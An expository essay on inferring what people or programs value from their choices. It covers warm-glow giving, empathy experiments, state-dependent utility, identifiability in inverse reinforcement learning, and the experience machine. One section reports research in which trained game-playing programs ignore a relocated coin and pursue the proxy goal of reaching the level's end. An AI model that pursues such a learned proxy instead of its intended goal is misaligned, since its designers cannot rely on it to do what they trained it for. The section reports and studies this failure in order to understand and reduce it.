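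Two earlier teams tried to measure altruism and warm glow together and reached opposite conclusions. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey found warm glow and no significant altruism. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found altruism that warm glow could not explain. Crumpler and Grossman suggest that the results may differ because of how much each team varied the cost of giving. The cost of contributing one token varied over a range of 19 tokens in Palfrey and Prisbrey's experiment, but took only two values in the other. The benefit to other people varied by similar amounts in both. The wider range of costs may have produced more of the behaviour that the warm-glow model predicts.

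### Books for a child after a fire

Most experiments on crowding out measured it once, at a single level of other people's giving. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that one measurement cannot separate the two motives. They use the utility function

utility = (1 − α − β) ln(own spending) + α ln(charity's total) + β ln(own gift),

where α is the weight on altruism and β the weight on warm glow. Suppose a donor has $40, others give $10, and each dollar moved from her to the charity reduces her gift by 80 cents. Weights of α = 0.40 and β = 0.10 fit this result, and so do α = 0.35 and β = 0.35. Even α = 0 and β = 0.80 fit it. In that case she always gives 80% of her income and cares nothing about the charity's total, so she gives 80 cents less simply because she is a dollar poorer.

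A second measurement, taken when others give more, can distinguish these donors. As the charity's total rises, another dollar for it matters less to an altruist, but the warm glow from her own gift doesn't depend on the total. A donor with both motives therefore responds less to others' giving as it increases. Crowding out stays complete for a pure altruist and at 80% for the donor who cares only about warm glow, however much others give.

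Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum for books for the child, and only the student could add to it. The American Red Cross delivered the books. Each student decided how much to give under six combinations of foundation gift and personal budget, knowing that the experimenters would pick one of the six decisions at random and carry it out. The average gift was $20.82.

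| Foundation's gift rises | Fall in student's gift per extra dollar, if the student has a dollar less | Fall in student's gift per extra dollar, if the student's budget stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| From $4 to $10 | $0.97 | $0.64 |
| From $28 to $34 | $0.82 | $0.42 |

The students looked like pure altruists at the lower level, where the data cannot distinguish 97 cents from a full dollar, but not at the higher level. If a team had measured crowding out at only one level, its conclusion would have depended on which level it chose. The drop between the levels is a little uncertain. When the researchers analysed all four budgets behind the first column together, they estimated the drop at 18 cents, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about 7% of the time. The drop in the second column is better established, since chance alone would produce one as large about 1% of the time.

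Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues use all six decisions to estimate that α is 0.594 and β is 0.021, so warm glow makes up only about 3% of the combined weight. Individual estimates differ widely. The researchers class 37 students as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and eight as wanting only the warm glow. They could not estimate weights for the remaining seven because those students gave everything or nothing so consistently.

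These weights fit poorly with the Saint Cloud experiment. When the charity's total is fixed, a donor with this utility function gives a share β / (1 − α) of her money, or about 5%. The students in that experiment gave about 20%. They may have got more enjoyment from giving, cared differently about the charities they had chosen, or wanted to save the experimenters money. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn against assuming that people give to their old university for the same reasons they give to a child after a fire.

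Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, varied the incentive to give in a real fundraiser to study how warm glow grows with the size of a gift. Among donors who said warm glow was their main motive, he estimates that a larger gift brings more of it, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

### Does the list of rivals ever end?

Warm glow covers whatever a donor gets from her own gift, which could be several things. Andreoni mentions social pressure and guilt among the possible motives for giving. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe someone who feels guilty unless she donates a certain percentage of her income, and count her as a warm-glow giver because her guilt does not depend on what the child receives. But a student might feel guilty if the child ended up with few books, whoever paid for them. Her guilt would then depend on the total, and the experiment would class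 her as a pure altruist.

Guilt raises the same problem for the experiments with Elaine. A woman who leaves no longer has to watch Elaine, but she may expect to feel guilty about leaving, especially if she felt for her. According to the textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, which cites Schaller and Cialdini, people may help because they expect to feel sad or guilty if they don't. In 1988, Batson's group tested guilt by giving some participants an excuse not to help, such as telling them that most people before them had declined. An excuse reduced helping among people who felt little empathy, but not among those who felt a lot.

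Batson's group tested several other rival explanations in the same way. Archer, Gollwitzer and their colleagues (1981) had suggested that empathic people help to avoid disapproval. In two later experiments, participants believed that nobody, including the person in need, would ever know if they refused, and those who felt more empathy were still more likely to help. Empathic people might also help for the joy of seeing someone recover. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this possibility. In two of them, participants learned that a needy person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, and could then choose to hear how that person was getting on. If empathic people wanted joy, they should have chosen to hear the news more often when improvement was more likely, but their choices did not follow that pattern.

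No finite series of experiments can rule out every egoistic explanation of helping, because a critic can always say that the helper only wanted the satisfaction of bringing about whatever she brought about. But new explanations have to fit all the earlier results, and most don't. Fear of disapproval does not explain why people help in secret, and a wish to be cheered up does not explain why empathy increased help with only one of two problems. A critic could give a different egoistic explanation for each experiment, but would then have to explain why people's motives keep changing to whichever one the experiment had not ruled out.

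The critic's better reply is that people may have several egoistic motives at once. Suppose a woman values avoiding guilt, avoiding disapproval and lifting her mood at £10 each, and helping costs her £15. She will still help if an experimenter removes any one of these motives, because the other two are worth £20. Three experiments could each seem to rule out one motive even though she cares nothing for the victim. To detect this, an experimenter would have to remove all three together, or make helping expensive enough that removing any one of them would change her decision.

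How much the experiments should persuade an observer also depends on how complete he thinks the list of rival explanations is. Suppose he begins with a credence of 50% that people like Elaine's watchers help for her sake, 9% in each of five known rivals, and 5% in some rival nobody has thought of. If experiments ruled out only the five known rivals, his credence in altruism would rise to about 91%. If he had instead begun with 25% for the unknown rival and 5% for each known rival, it would rise to only about 67%. Each year that critics look for a better rival and fail to find one can reduce his remaining doubt, because the failure is some evidence that none exists.

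Expecting to feel guilty also doesn't show that a woman helps Elaine in order to avoid guilt. If she minds Elaine's suffering, she will probably expect to feel guilty if she leaves, but the guilt may only be a sign of what she minds. An experimenter could test her motive by offering her a pill that would prevent the guilt but leave Elaine to receive the shocks. If she wants only to avoid guilt, she should prefer the pill to taking the shocks herself.

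## What if we do not know what the person believes?

Elaine received no electric shocks, but the women watching her believed she had, and many offered to take her place. People choose according to what they believe their options will bring. A new option can therefore separate two properties while the chooser still believes they go together.

As with morphine, a patient may want a drug that stops only the pain because she wrongly thinks it also quiets her nerves. If the clinic switched to such a drug without telling our patient, she would pay up to £100 for it whichever property she minds.

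A false belief can also separate properties that in fact coincide. If the clinic told her that the ordinary anaesthetic stops only the nerve activity, and she believed it, she would pay at most *b*, her disutility of nerve activity, for her first dose.

An observer learns nothing from a separating case that the patient considers impossible. He may offer her a treatment that stops the nerve activity and leaves the pain. If she is certain that pain can't outlast the nerve activity, she won't believe him and will value the treatment at £100, as she would any other anaesthetic. How much she would mind pain without nerve activity has no effect on her choice.

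### A pill that might not stop the pain

Suppose a pill certainly stops the nerve activity, and she knows this, but she isn't sure about the pain. Let *q* be her credence that the pain will persist. As before, her choices have shown that a + b = 100, where *a* is her disutility of felt pain, and we assume that the two weights add up. Going without treatment has a utility of −100, and taking the pill has an expected utility of −aq − fee. The most she would pay is therefore

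value of the pill = 100 − aq.

If she pays at most £70, then aq = 30, which fits many combinations of belief and motive.

| Her credence that the pain persists (*q*) | Disutility of felt pain (*a*) | Disutility of nerve activity (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0 |

The first and last patients buy and refuse the pill at the same prices. The first expects no pain relief and pays to stop the nerve activity, while the last doesn't mind the nerve activity and pays for a 70% chance of pain relief.

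The observer can still infer from the £70 that *a* is at least 30, since *q* can't be more than 1. If he could also find out that she thinks the pain is more likely to go than to stay, he would know that *a* is over 60 and that she minds the pain more than the nerve activity.

Her beliefs also affect what we can infer from the £100, which equals a + b only if she was sure that the ordinary anaesthetic would work. If she thought it had an 80% chance of stopping both properties and a 20% chance of stopping neither, then 0.8(a + b) = 100, so a + b is £125.

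### Reading her credence from a bet

Economists usually infer credences from bets. Suppose the observer offers her a choice between two vouchers for dinner that evening, one valid only if the pain persists after the pill and one valid only if it stops. If she doesn't care which she gets, she seems to think the two outcomes equally likely, so *q* would be 0.5.

But pain might change how much the dinner is worth to her. If she would enjoy it half as much in pain, she is indifferent between the vouchers only if she thinks the pain is twice as likely to persist as to stop. If a good dinner would comfort her, and so be worth twice as much to her in pain, she is indifferent only if she thinks the pain is twice as likely to stop as to persist. We assume that the pill's fee comes out of savings she will spend after the burn has healed, so a pound is worth the same to her whether or not the pain persists.

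| Value of dinner in pain, compared with dinner without pain | *q* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2/3 | 45 | 55 |
| The same | 1/2 | 60 | 40 |
| Twice | 1/3 | 90 | 10 |

Utility is *state-dependent* when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) mentions insurance, legal judgments, property and medical decisions as settings where economists have reason to expect this.

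The problem is general. If someone gives state 1 probability p₁ and an option has utility u₁ in that state, the option's expected utility is the sum of p₁u₁ and the matching products for the other states. If we multiply every utility in state 1 by a positive number k₁ and divide the state's probability by k₁, the product p₁u₁ stays the same. We can do this for each state, using any positive number. The new probabilities may not add up to one, so we divide them all by their total. This divides every option's expected utility by the same amount, so the person's ranking of options and choices don't change. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that with two states, any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices if the observer adjusts the utilities to match.

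This argument depends on expected utility. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that choices can often identify both beliefs and utilities when people depart from expected utility because they are unsure of the probabilities. An observer could use this result only if our patient departs from expected utility in a suitable way.

A cash bet can mislead the observer about her credence without misleading him about what she minds. Suppose a burn bad enough to defeat the pill would also keep her off work, so that pain, nerve activity and money would all matter twice as much to her in that state. If she is indifferent between winning £10 in that state and winning £10 in the other, her credence in it is 1/3. Let pain still be worth £60 to her and nerve activity £40. Then

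going without = ⅓ × (−200) + ⅔ × (−100) ≈ −133

the pill at £70 = ⅓ × (−260) + ⅔ × (−70) ≈ −133.

So £70 is still the most she would pay. An observer who inferred from the bet that *q* is 0.5 would be wrong about her credence, but his answer of £60 and £40 would be correct, because the state changes the value of the fee and the winnings in the same proportion. His answer would be wrong if pain changed the value of money but not how much she minds the nerve activity.

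### Mr. Smith and his wife's operation

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known account of how choices reveal beliefs in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an *act* assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, they determine a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. Each consequence has the same utility in every state.

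Two of Savage's postulates are meant to make this reasonable. The third implies that if someone prefers £100 to nothing, he would also rather win £100 if a given event happens than win nothing, unless he treats the event as irrelevant to his choices. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events he would rather bet on.

The mathematician Robert Aumann objected to this approach in a letter that the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to infer from Mr. Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. If money would mean less to him after her death, he may bet on her survival even though he expects her to die.

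In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways in which the death of Mr. Smith's wife might affect him. In each, £*x* is worth *x* to him if she survives.

| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Value of £*x* to him then | His credence that she dies | What Savage's method infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | no consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | her death is less likely than something impossible |
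| Devastated | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | her death has probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband violates the fourth postulate. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in ten that his wife will survive and be home within a week. If the prize is £100, he would rather bet on that than on her death, because the first bet is worth 10 to him and the second is worth 5. If the prize is £9, he would rather bet on her death, because the first bet is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 1.5. The ascetic husband violates the third postulate, since he would turn down a free ticket that pays £1 if she dies.

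The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so an observer can't tell from their choices that anything is wrong. Under the theory, we use the one description of the downhearted husband in which money is worth the same to him in both states, and that description gets his credence wrong. Baccelli concludes that even when all the postulates hold, an observer can safely infer only that a person gives some probability to any event that affects his choices.

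Savage replied that the consequences needed a fuller description. Mr. Smith receives either £50 with his wife alive or £50 with his wife dead. If these are different consequences, they can have different utilities, and utility again depends only on the consequence.

This reply causes trouble because Savage's theory also needs *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. One such act would have to give Mr. Smith £50 and a living wife even if the operation killed her. Aumann's letter anticipated this kind of problem. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes his example of a nonsensical act, "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Baccelli adds that Savage's reply makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that money can be worth more or less to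 someone who is ill.

Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, find the same difficulty in an example from Savage's book. A woman going to a picnic has to choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket without knowing whether there will be water nearby. Savage describes the consequences as experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends. A constant act with the swim as its consequence would have to let her enjoy it even at a picnic with no water. Gaifman and Liu show that for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, the theory needs only two constant acts. This removes most of the impossible acts, but the observer still has to assume that the difference in value between the two constant consequences is the same in every state.

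### When she can change the odds

Drèze looked for information in cases where the person can influence the event being bet on, although this influence usually makes bets harder to interpret. An archer who will receive $100 if he misses has a reason to miss on purpose, so his taking the bet shows little about how good he thinks his aim is. Economists call this *moral hazard*. In *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*, Drèze built a theory that allows for both moral hazard and state-dependent utility.

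In the pill example, the patient's influence over the pain could help us work out her credence. Suppose she can make the pain less likely by keeping her hand still, which is no trouble to her. The observer promises her money if the pain persists. She will keep still as long as the money is worth less to her than avoiding the pain. If she stops when the promise reaches £60, then *a* is 60. Since *aq* = 30, her credence that the pain will persist if she keeps still must be 0.5.

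Someone who can influence events prefers to learn early which bet she holds, so that she can act on it. In Drèze's theory, her choices about timing can reveal this preference even if the observer does not see what she does. But the method works only if the person has some influence and knows it. Drèze and Rustichini say in a survey that where people have no influence, observable choices do not identify their probabilities. The method therefore does not apply to Mr. Smith, who can do nothing to help his wife survive.

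### When the observer states the odds

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a remedy that works for Mr. Smith. The observer asks him to rank imaginary lotteries with stated chances for every combination of outcome and prize. One lottery might give a 60% chance that his wife lives and he has £50, and a 40% chance that she dies and he has £20. His opinion about the operation doesn't affect his ranking, so the ranking shows how much he would value money if she lives and if she dies.

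The observer then compares these answers with his real bets. The downhearted husband bets as if his wife were twice as likely to survive as to die, but his answers about the lotteries show that money would be worth half as much to him if she died. After correcting for this, the observer finds that the husband believes the two outcomes are equally likely.

The remedy can't recover the devastated husband's credence, because no amount of money would matter to him after his wife's death. But Baccelli points out that the observer could still learn from the lotteries why he ignores bets on her death. If he valued money after her death in the lotteries but not in his bets, the observer could conclude that he thinks she is certain to live.

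The method assumes that within each state, the person ranks prizes the same way whether the lottery is imaginary or the bet is real. Given this assumption and the usual ones of expected utility, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves that a probability and a state-dependent utility function represent his preferences.

It also uses unusual evidence. If one lottery gives his wife a 60% chance of survival and another gives her 90%, Mr. Smith has to compare choosing while holding one belief with choosing while holding the other. Nobody ever faces such a choice, because people act on the beliefs they have. Baccelli accepts this drawback and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

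### Who decides whether it still hurts?

Everyone can see whether Mrs. Smith survived, so bets on her operation are easy to settle. But settling a bet on whether our patient is still in pain normally depends on her word. If she will win £10 for persisting pain, she has a reason to say that it hurts even if it doesn't. The money the observer promised her for pain that persists while she keeps still gives her the same reason.

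Recording nerve activity in her hand wouldn't help, because the pill stops it whether or not she is in pain. If the observer used her facial expression instead, her bet would be about her expression, and people can look as if they are in pain without feeling any.

The observer could instead offer her bets on whether the next patient to take the pill, who has no money at stake, will report pain. If the prize is worth the same to her whether or not that patient reports pain, her bets will show how likely she thinks the report is. That probability equals *q* only if she expects the pill to affect her as it affects other people and expects the other patient to report truthfully.

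There may be a simpler solution for our patient, because a clinic can decide by lot whether her pain stops, which nobody can do with Mrs. Smith's life. Suppose a pharmacist mixes equal numbers of two kinds of capsule, both of which stop the nerve activity but only one of which also stops the pain. He explains this to the patient and lets her draw one unseen. If she believes him, *q* is 0.5 and the observer doesn't need a bet. If the most she would pay to draw a capsule is £70, then 0.5a = 30, so *a* is 60 and *b* is 40.

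Medical records are a poor substitute for the draw, because they show how often the pain persists, not what the patient believes. If the pain persists in half of all patients, the observer might set *q* at 0.5, but a patient who hasn't seen the records might think her own chance is 30%. If she would then pay at most £70, she minds only the pain, and an observer who uses 0.5 will wrongly conclude that £40 of her £100 is for avoiding nerve activity.

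## What does watching the same agent in several environments add?

Our patient has to take a bus to the clinic to have her burn treated. She may dislike the bus and still take it because it gets her to the treatment. An observer who watches a sequence of her actions has to work out which steps she values for themselves and which she takes for the sake of later ones.

Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and a program learns by trial and error how to collect them. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to infer the rewards from the behaviour.

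The *agent* is the person or program that acts, and the *state* is the agent's current situation, such as being at home with a burn. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number for a single step. The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. With daily steps and γ = 0.9, £100 tomorrow counts as £90 today. The agent tries to maximise

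reward today + γ × reward tomorrow + γ² × reward the day after + …

An *environment* consists of the states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads to each state.

### What one environment leaves open

Suppose our patient can be in three states: at home with the burn, at the clinic, or treated. She takes one action a day until she is treated, and every reward after that is 0. Her rewards are in pounds and include fares, fees and each day's pain.

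| State | Action | Next state | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | Home | −20 | −20 |
| Home | Take the bus | Clinic | −30 | 60 |
| Clinic | Have the treatment | Treated | −40 | −140 |
| Clinic | Go back | Home | −30 | −130 |

The new rewards come from a transformation called *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state she leaves, s′ is the state she enters, and Φ assigns a number to each state. Φ can be any function that gives 0 to a final state such as being treated. The table uses Φ = 100 for the clinic and 0 for the other two states, with γ = 0.9.

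Under the old rewards, taking the bus and then having the treatment is worth −30 + 0.9 × (−40) = −66. Under the new ones it is worth 60 + 0.9 × (−140), which is also −66. Staying at home forever is worth −200 either way. Once she is at the clinic, having the treatment immediately beats going home and coming back for it by 49.4 under both sets of rewards. So in both cases her best policy is to take the bus and then have the treatment.

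The new rewards nevertheless describe a very different patient, who loves travelling to the clinic and hates the treatment. The transformation adds a £90 reward for taking the bus and a £100 charge for leaving the clinic a day later. At γ = 0.9, the later charge is equivalent to £90 on the day she takes the bus, so the two cancel.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much stays open even if the observer has unlimited data from one environment. They assume an agent who sometimes takes the worse action, but does so less often the worse it is:

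log(probability of action 1 / probability of action 2) = (long-run value of action 1 − long-run value of action 2) / λ

The number λ measures how random the choices are. The observer can infer differences in long-run value from how often the agent takes each action, but long-run value combines the immediate reward with everything that follows. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can pick any long-run value for each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. With ten states and four actions per state, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so ten stay free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

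An agent who never makes mistakes reveals even less. If every reward were the same, every action would be equally good, so a constant reward fits any behaviour by such an agent.

### Which data leave which ambiguities?

Actions are only one source of evidence about rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogue what an observer could not determine about the reward from each of several sources, even with unlimited data.

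| What the observer learns | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| How often an imperfect agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same |
| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, the unit of measurement, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
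| Imperfect choices between parts of histories | Rewards for impossible steps |

The last source in the table is the most informative, since it fixes the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. But if no action there can lead to nerve activity without pain, the reward for that state remains undetermined, so even these data don't resolve our patient's case.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward function is often harmless. An observer who only wants to compute the best policy for the same environment can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. But the ambiguity can matter when he moves to a different environment. Suppose a treatment works half the time, and its average reward is −70. That average fits a patient whose reward is −40 when it works and −100 when it fails, and also one whose reward is −70 in both cases.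 At a clinic where the treatment works nine times in ten, the average would be −46 for the first patient and still −70 for the second.

### Adding a second environment

A second environment can rule out the new rewards in our example. Suppose the bus to the clinic starts breaking down half the time, leaving the patient at home for the day. Under the old rewards, she should keep taking the bus until it gets her to the clinic, and then have the treatment. Under the new rewards, she should keep taking the bus but go home whenever she reaches the clinic. The bus is still worth taking because, on days when it breaks down, she gets £90 for taking it and does not have to pay £100 for leaving the clinic the next day.

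Changing her patience would also distinguish the two sets of rewards. With γ = 0.5, she should stay at home under the old rewards, but under the new ones she should travel back and forth forever without having the treatment.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two environments, or under two discount factors, can identify its reward function up to a constant. The reward function must be the same in both cases, and the cases must differ enough that only adding a constant to it would preserve the agent's behaviour in both. Behaviour cannot reveal the constant because adding, say, £5 to every reward, including those after treatment, changes no choice.

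The breakdowns alone don't meet this condition. Our patient would behave the same way in both environments if each day before the treatment cost her £10 less and the treatment itself were worth £100 more to her. To rule this out, the observer could watch her in an environment where the treatment also fails half the time. Alternatively, observing her only in the original environment, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, would be enough.

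The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on the state and the action, but not on where the action leads. If our patient got the £90 only when the bus reached the clinic, the breakdowns would not help the observer. Andrew Ng and his colleagues showed in 1999 that this kind of potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

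In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies from finite data. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in those estimates can produce large errors in the inferred rewards, much as highly correlated variables can produce large errors in a regression's coefficients.

Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can design environments, choosing freely where each action leads, needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

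### Why coinciding features stay together

None of these results separates pain from nerve activity if the two coincide in every state of every environment. As with her choices from menus, only the total weight of the two affects what she does. An observer could therefore learn her reward for every state she can be in and still not know how much of the £100 is for pain.

What another environment adds depends on how it differs from the others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that what an observer can identify depends on how the agent's possible paths can differ in their features. In one example, two grid worlds contain the same two features in different layouts. Data from one world are enough to recover a reward function that works in both, but data from the other leave an ambiguity that can lead to mistakes in the first. When pain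 and nerve activity coincide everywhere, any two paths differ equally in both, whatever the layout.

Observing more agents may not help either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of agents is enough to identify the full reward function if the environment includes variables that the agents cannot influence. The freezing waiting room was a similar case, since a patient's choices among treatments could not show how much she hated the room.

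### The coin at the end of the level

A coincidence can also leave a learner without the information it needs. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for getting it. When they then moved the coin to random places, the programs generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

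A program that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), and their trained program got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that just moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained program's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a program would hit an invisible coin. Their programs did somewhat better than that too, so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior.

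The learner and the observer face different problems. In training, running to the end of the level always earned the reward for the coin, so the rewards did not favor getting the coin over reaching the end. An observer who watched the trained program only on those levels could not tell which goal it was pursuing. But the observer can build new levels that separate the goals and see where the program goes, even though the training rewards did not determine which goal it should pursue.

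### How many separating levels does a learner need?

Langosco and colleagues found that the programs pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Later work shows that 2% is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained programs on three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. With ordinary training, programs pursued the wrong goal in this game and one other until about 10% of the levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

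The same team also tried training methods that repeat the levels on which a program falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that always heads for the corner falls short mainly when the cheese is somewhere else, so these methods give it more practice on the levels that separate the goals. With these methods, having 1% of such levels was enough in the corner game. The methods depend on good estimates of the best possible score, and with poor estimates one of them did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. If the original set contained no levels that separate the goals, training could succeed only if the method could create some by editing existing ones.

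### What an observer can learn about a trained program

After moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues still could not tell whether their program was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been before, or just moving right. They tested this with a wall that the program could pass through. The program went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

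A different part of the program, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An observer who relied on those estimates would have concluded that the program's goal was to reach the wall, but the program didn't stop at the wall.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such programs have consistent preferences when the colour and shape they were trained to find appear in different objects. They trained 108 programs to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again, usually with a different object. They offered each program 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and used some of the program's choices to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often in 89.73% of the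 remaining pairs. The programs' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had not required them to choose between such objects.

Shape generally influenced these programs more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze test. They trained a program to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An observer therefore can't assume that the same kind of feature will always have more influence.

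A program's preferences can also depend on its earlier training. In Brown and Young's experiments, preferences from the first round of training often persisted after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the rounds could substantially change the program's final preferences. An observer who knew only the most recent training goal could therefore wrongly predict what the program would pursue.

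### Keeping both readings open

Designers could have a program notice when correlated features separate, instead of letting it settle on one goal. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call such a separation *model splintering*. Their example is the old definition of death as the heart stopping, which worked as long as people whose hearts stopped never woke up. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day, so people had to decide which of the old signs they meant by "death".

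Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to CoinRun. They trained a program on the usual levels, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two hypotheses, one that the reward was for getting the coin and the other that it was for reaching the right-hand end. A cautious version of the program pursued the average of the two and got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at two pictures, one for each hypothesis, and picked the one that showed success. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the program got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

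The cautious version did better because a program that pursues both goals will get the coin more often than one that pursues only the wrong goal. It did not identify the right goal. It also needed levels that separated the goals, because the algorithm could not distinguish the two hypotheses using the original levels.

The evidence comes from a single game. Armstrong and Gorman were at the company Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check why it produced only these two hypotheses. If neither had matched the true goal, averaging them or asking a person to choose between them would not have recovered it.

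Armstrong and colleagues stress that their program received no reward information from the new levels. But the person who picked the picture knew that the designers wanted the coin, and that choice gave the program information missing from the training rewards.

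## Can hypothetical choices, reports or brain data settle what real choices leave open?

If nobody can offer our patient a treatment that separates pain from nerve activity, the observer can still ask her to imagine one. For example, the observer can ask whether she would pay to stop the nerve activity if the pain were certain to remain. Her answer may differ from what she would do if a clinic really made the offer.

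Even if no clinic ever sells the treatment, there can be a fact about what she would do if offered it. If the observer knew that fact, he could work out how much she minds the nerve activity as he would from a real purchase, under the same assumptions about additivity and her understanding of the offer. Her answer to a hypothetical question is only evidence of that fact, and may be wrong.

Suppose the observer puts the odds at 9 to 1 that she minds only the feeling rather than only the nerve activity. He expects 90% of people who mind only the feeling to say they would pay nothing. He expects 30% of people who mind only the nerve activity to say the same, because some will imagine the offer inaccurately. If she says she would pay nothing, the odds rise to 27 to 1. If she says she would pay, they fall to about 1.3 to 1. How much he learns depends on how often people in each group answer wrongly,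 and he can't find that out from her answer.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have argued for fifty years about an imagined choice of this kind. Pleasant experiences are usually experiences of real things, so someone who enjoys a friend's company normally has a friend. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that gives you the experience without the real thing. You float in a tank while electrodes stimulate your brain so that you seem to be making a friend or writing a great novel. Someone who wanted only pleasant experiences would plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have taken their refusal to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself.

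Most people do refuse Nozick's version. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put it to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 preferred reality. But a person who refuses also keeps the life she knows, stays with her family and avoids the risk that the machine will break. Researchers have also changed the scenario to separate a preference for reality from some of these other reasons for refusing. The table gives results from Weijers, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard's 2010 study of American undergraduates, and Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017).

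| What people had to decide | People asked | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to plug into Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Whether to stay in a machine or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| Whether to stay in a machine or wake up as a millionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| What is best for a stranger who would be much happier in a machine | 77 | 55% |
| What is best for a stranger who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
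| Whether to accept a permanent place in a machine | 140 | 42% |
| The same, after all their family and friends have entered machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, and that they could now leave. In Nozick's version, the real life is also the familiar one. In De Brigard's, the familiar life is the unreal one. Let *r* be what it is worth to someone that her life is real, *s* what it is worth to keep the life she knows, and *p* the value of any extra pleasure in the machine. If these add up, then

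Nozick's version: she stays in reality if r + s > p

De Brigard's version: she leaves the machine if r > s + p.

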